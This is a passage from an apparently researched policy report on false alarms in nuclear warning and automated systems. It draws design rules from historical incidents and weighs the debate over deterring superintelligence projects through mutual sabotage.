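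| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as reported by Bessent | No major military operation "without a human being involved" | Starting a major operation |

The 2024 statement was the first of its kind between the two countries and followed months of reported Chinese reluctance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The November 2026 understanding seems broader because it applies to military action in general, but Bessent first described it as covering "any military decisions" and then spoke only of major ones. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

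The UN General Assembly has also addressed the subject in two non-binding resolutions, first 79/239 on military AI in general and then one in 2025 on AI in nuclear command and control. In its comments on resolution 79/239, Russia called human control an important constraint but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. Russia may have wanted to avoid limits on its own systems, but its objection is fair. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also finds no shared understanding of these terms.

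The Pentagon's 2012 definition counts a human as "in the loop" if a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorize attacks on them. A president who ordered a launch after reading a mistaken AI summary would meet that standard. The American commitments on "informing" the president go further by requiring a person to help prepare the evidence, but an officer who approved the summary without looking at the sensor data might satisfy them too.

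People controlled the weapons during every known false alarm, so a ban on automated launch would not have applied to any of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls for a formal commitment to human control. It also calls for technical talks on automatic barriers against escalation and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would help whether or not AI had caused the mistake.

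According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries agreed in September to hold a regular AI dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. If the incident channel covers military systems, one side could use it to explain that a software fault had put its forces on alert.

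## What rules follow for automated systems that can trigger drastic responses?

The false alarms support eight rules for building a warning system and responding to it. These rules are more specific than a promise to keep humans in control, which does not help a person whose screen shows a convincing false alarm. Each rule has a drawback and would fail in some cases.

| Rule | Incident that supports it | Cost | Where it would fail |
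| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep test data physically apart from live channels | The simulated attack on NORAD's displays, November 1979 | Duplicate equipment, and less testing of the live system itself | A drill that fools a person instead of a computer |
| Make idle messages unlike alarms | The zeros that became twos, June 1980 | Line tests no longer show that a real alarm would get through | A fault that produces a complete, correctly formatted alarm |
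| Require evidence from different physical principles | The sunlit clouds of September 1983 | About 12 minutes, if radar must confirm a satellite's warning | An attacker who blinds one kind of sensor first |
| Check that the threat is physically possible | The Moon over Thule, 1960 | The system may reject a new kind of weapon | The Norwegian rocket of 1995, which flew much like a Trident |
| Treat a lost link as ambiguous | SAC's dead lines, November 1961 | A separate way to check, and the time to use it | An attack that begins by cutting the links |
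| Match the response to the confidence, with reversible steps first | The bomber engines that crews started and shut down, June 1980 | Tired crews, and activity that the other side may notice | A Patriot battery in automatic mode, where a precaution fired a missile |
| Preserve time to doubt | Mount Hebo, 1979, where the predicted impact never came | Possible loss of the missiles in silos | The USS Vincennes, whose captain had time but misread the evidence |
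| Investigate harmless false alarms as seriously as damaging ones | The false counts of 28 May 1980, six days before bomber crews started their engines | Experts' time | A fault that nobody can reproduce, like that of November 1979 |

The rules can conflict. An officer who waits for radar to confirm a satellite's warning uses time that the president may need. A country can accept the delay if its forces would survive an attack, or if a quick launch would achieve little.

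In the fall of 1979, William Odom argued inside the White House against the new option to launch under attack, which he thought would achieve little. In a memo that the National Security Archive (2019) later published, he wrote that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack, and that the planned targets would be "empty Soviet silos". A president who launched quickly would have saved the missiles from destruction but used many of them on those empty silos.

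Checking whether a detection is physically possible takes little computation, but a system should not discard a detection because it fails the check. For example, a computer that accepted only the path of an unpowered missile would reject hypersonic gliders, which steer inside the atmosphere. It is safer to report the object together with the reason for doubting it. NORAD's staff had roughly this information in 1960, when the alarm reached level five without a predicted impact.

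Investigating harmless alarms would have been practical at NORAD, whose own equipment produced only a few false messages a year. Getting people to care about such alarms is harder. The mistaken chatbot report about a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 also ended without harm, and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, complains that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention to a real danger.

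### Agreements between governments

Governments can also tell each other about events that might cause an alarm. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised advance notice of any launch that would send a missile beyond their own territory toward the other country.

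Few of the known false alarms fit that wording well. The solar storm of 1967 would have fit, because it looked like interference. In November 1979 and June 1980, American sensors detected no missiles or interference, so the duty to notify did not clearly apply. Another article allowed but did not require either side to send a message about an unexplained nuclear incident. The Soviet missiles that caused the alarm of March 1980 landed in Kamchatka, so Moscow probably had no duty to announce them.

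In September 1976 the two governments signed a protocol on NUCFLASH messages, which are urgent warnings of a possible nuclear war. It took effect the following March. The National Security Archive thinks it may have stayed entirely secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013.

A 1988 agreement made launch notices more systematic by requiring each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile test, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The START I treaty of 1991 extended this requirement to launches that use the same types of missile to carry objects into space or the upper atmosphere.

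The notices go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) write in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that staff there test the line with human contact every two hours. They argue that the centers have proved their worth, but concede that it is hard to measure how much the centers have reduced the risk of war.

Testing the line twelve times a day would not have prevented the 1995 alarm, because Norway's notice was lost after it reached Moscow. Finding that kind of gap requires sending a practice notice and then asking the radar's operators whether they received it.

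The most ambitious arrangement, a center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share warning data, never opened. Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set it up in June 2000. They had reason to think it could work, because officers from both countries had sat together in Colorado around New Year 2000 in case the date change upset their computers. But disputes over taxes and legal liability held it up. Russia would have more to gain from the center now that it has so few working early-warning satellites. In a crisis, though, when Russian officers would need the shared data most, they might suspect that the Americans were feeding them false data.

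### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent examination of how nuclear weapons and their supporting systems might lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in late 2021.

In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every country with nuclear weapons to hold reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as designed, that engineers could test them adequately and that human judgment remained central. The article argues that AI may undermine all three assumptions. It recommends that reviews also cover tools outside nuclear command, such as those for intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, because they shape how leaders interpret a warning. It adds that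 the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. A useful review team would therefore need both kinds of expertise.

A review achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The General Accounting Office criticized NORAD's 427M computer system, for example, but the Air Force still accepted the system. Reviewers probably need some power to delay a system, though a military will resist giving them that power.

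### Hawaii, January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones across the state a warning of an incoming ballistic missile and told people to seek shelter immediately. No sensor had detected a missile, and the agency was running a drill at the time.

An official of the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting and telephone regulator, explained the mistake to the Senate Commerce Committee. The recording that started the drill contained the words "EXERCISE EXERCISE EXERCISE", but also the text of a live alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One officer mistook the drill for a real attack and sent the alert.

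Separate test equipment would not have helped, because an officer who believed in the attack would have gone to the live system. The rule that idle messages should not resemble alarms applies more directly. A drill should never contain the wording of a real alert, no matter how often it repeats the word "exercise".

Hawaii's emergency management agency had not required a second officer to confirm the missile alert, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Requiring confirmation would probably have stopped the false alert, because other officers in the room had understood that this was a drill. It is still a fairly weak safeguard, since both officers would have been judging the same confusing recording.

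A call to US Pacific Command would have been better. The command was responsible for warning the state of real missile threats, and it quickly established that there was no threat, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also reported. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a one-minute call would have used about a twentieth of the warning time.

Sheltering does limited harm if the alert is false, so it makes sense to order it on weaker evidence than launching a missile would require. But how easily a step can be reversed depends on the procedure for reversing it, and the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had not planned how to retract an alert. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* records that it took 13 minutes to post the first official denial on social media and 38 to send a correction through the alert system, long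 after a real missile would have landed.

### The stock market crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell steeply within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Regulators concluded that one large automated sale had set off the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 stock index futures used a program that set its selling rate at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program finished selling within 20 minutes.

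High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster.

A rough model shows when such a loop runs out of control. Suppose the program sells *S* contracts in one minute and each changes hands *k* times. Those trades add *kS* to the volume, which makes the program sell an additional 0.09*kS* contracts in the next minute. If *k* is more than about 11, this exceeds *S*, and the selling accelerates even without any other trading.

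The program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but part of that volume came from its own sales. Two nuclear powers could get into a similar loop if each took the other's precautions as evidence of an attack. Evidence therefore also has to be independent of the system's own recent actions.

The futures stopped falling after the exchange's computers automatically suspended trading for five seconds. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far too quickly. Such pauses give people time to question sudden price moves and do little harm, because most investors lose nothing by waiting a few minutes.

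But trading pauses can cause trouble when many happen at once. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to price a fund when trading in some of the shares it held had also stopped.

The investigation was quick and public. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page from the American futures regulator, lists preliminary findings from 18 May 2010, 12 days after the crash, and full findings from 30 September. Outsiders could check and dispute the explanation, which they could not do with NORAD's secret report on the November 1979 alarm.

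### Deterrence by sabotaging AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence in which a false alarm could lead one country to attack another. It argues that a country with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could dominate the rest, so its rivals would sabotage the project first. The paper proposes turning this threat of sabotage into a stable standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no country tries for a monopoly because it expects the others to disable its project. Attacks could begin with covert interference in model training and rise to missile strikes on data centers.

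This depends on recognizing a dangerous project correctly. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives examples of a false alarm and a missed threat. American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might watch the chips and miss a new model design that mattered more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors.

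Low base rates cause the same problem here as in missile warning. Suppose one in 100 of a rival's large computing projects is dangerous, and intelligence officers recognize 90 percent of dangerous projects but mistake 5 percent of harmless ones for dangerous. They would report about six projects in 100, and five of the six would be harmless. Requiring confirmation from a second source with the same error rates would raise the share of correct warnings from 15 to 77 percent if the two sources' errors were independent, but a rival that disguised its projects well could fool both at once.

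#### The critics

In their 2025 RAND Corporation commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr explains that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack, because AI is likely to improve unevenly and in many small steps.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025). A country can't make a credible threat unless it can see when its rival crosses the line, and it needs the inspections to see that.

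MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

That is a serious weakness in a deterrent, but it makes a mistaken first step less harmful. Spoiling a training run can be a reversible response to an uncertain warning, as long as the victim does not retaliate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think the victim might. They note that in 2018 the United States reserved the option of answering a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

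#### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. They think countries will consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on gradual steps, keep talking and build up inspections. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly supports them. It warns that deterrence could lead to escalation, since there is always someone who does not receive the order, but finds that a race raises the same risk.

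Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without human help, as a line that no country should cross. They also argue that a line need not be exact. The United States has never specified what would bring a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

Vague red lines can deter, but they don't help an intelligence officer decide whether a particular data center has crossed one. Wrongly deciding that it has would start the attack.

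The two sides disagree most sharply about a country that hides or fortifies its AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if it did so while refusing inspections and ignoring earlier warnings, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions. The rule about lost links suggests more caution, because a country might fortify a data center only out of fear of sabotage. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and fortifying AI facilities so that nobody can gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar case for resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, whose title recalls the Cold War idea of riding out an attack. If one country followed this advice while its rival followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, the rival could mistake the first country's precautions for preparations for domination.

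In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that such threats or attacks will delay AI development by at least six months. This figure is the product of three guesses: a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that it would then resort to effective sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

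#### A line that others can see

An older dispute over banning nuclear tests suggests one way forward. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions could be summed up by how many inspections a year each side would accept to check whether a suspicious tremor was an earthquake or a bomb. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number, and that summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where detection was easier, but not underground.

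MIRI's suggestion for AI follows the same logic. It would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, because these are easier to monitor than what a model can do. The drawback is that countries would also give up or delay many harmless uses of AI.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Large price swings happen every year, so market regulators can learn from experience how well their pauses work. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so missile-warning operators have no such record, and there is none for rival AI projects either. The share of AI projects that are dangerous would also probably rise as the technology improved, so ten years of false alarms would be little help in judging an alarm in the eleventh year.

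The time available to respond differs even more. Trading programs can move prices faster than a person can react, so only an automatic pause can give people time to think. Missile warning allows minutes. Hendrycks and Khoja expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for inspections and negotiation. If it took only days, as some of their critics think possible, leaders would face much the same pressure as they do under launch on warning.

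The Thule false alarm involved no deception, but a country with a secret AI project would try to deceive observers. Arnold expects such a country to spread false information that understates its progress. AI also has no equivalent of an impact prediction. A missile's impact point can be predicted because its path is constrained by physics, whereas a data center used to train a dangerous model may look from outside like one used to answer customers' questions. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise lists the difficulty of observing the critical threshold among the first limits of the nuclear analogy.

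How much harm a missed threat would do may matter most. A country with submarines at sea can miss the start of a nuclear attack and still retaliate, so it has a strong reason to wait for better evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could take away the ability to retaliate. Mazarr thinks no single advance is likely to give one country that much power, and Delaney doubts that even superintelligence could easily disable every nuclear weapon. If Mazarr and Delaney are right, a country could miss a warning about a rival's AI and still respond later. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a country that waits for proof could permanently lose the ability to retaliate.
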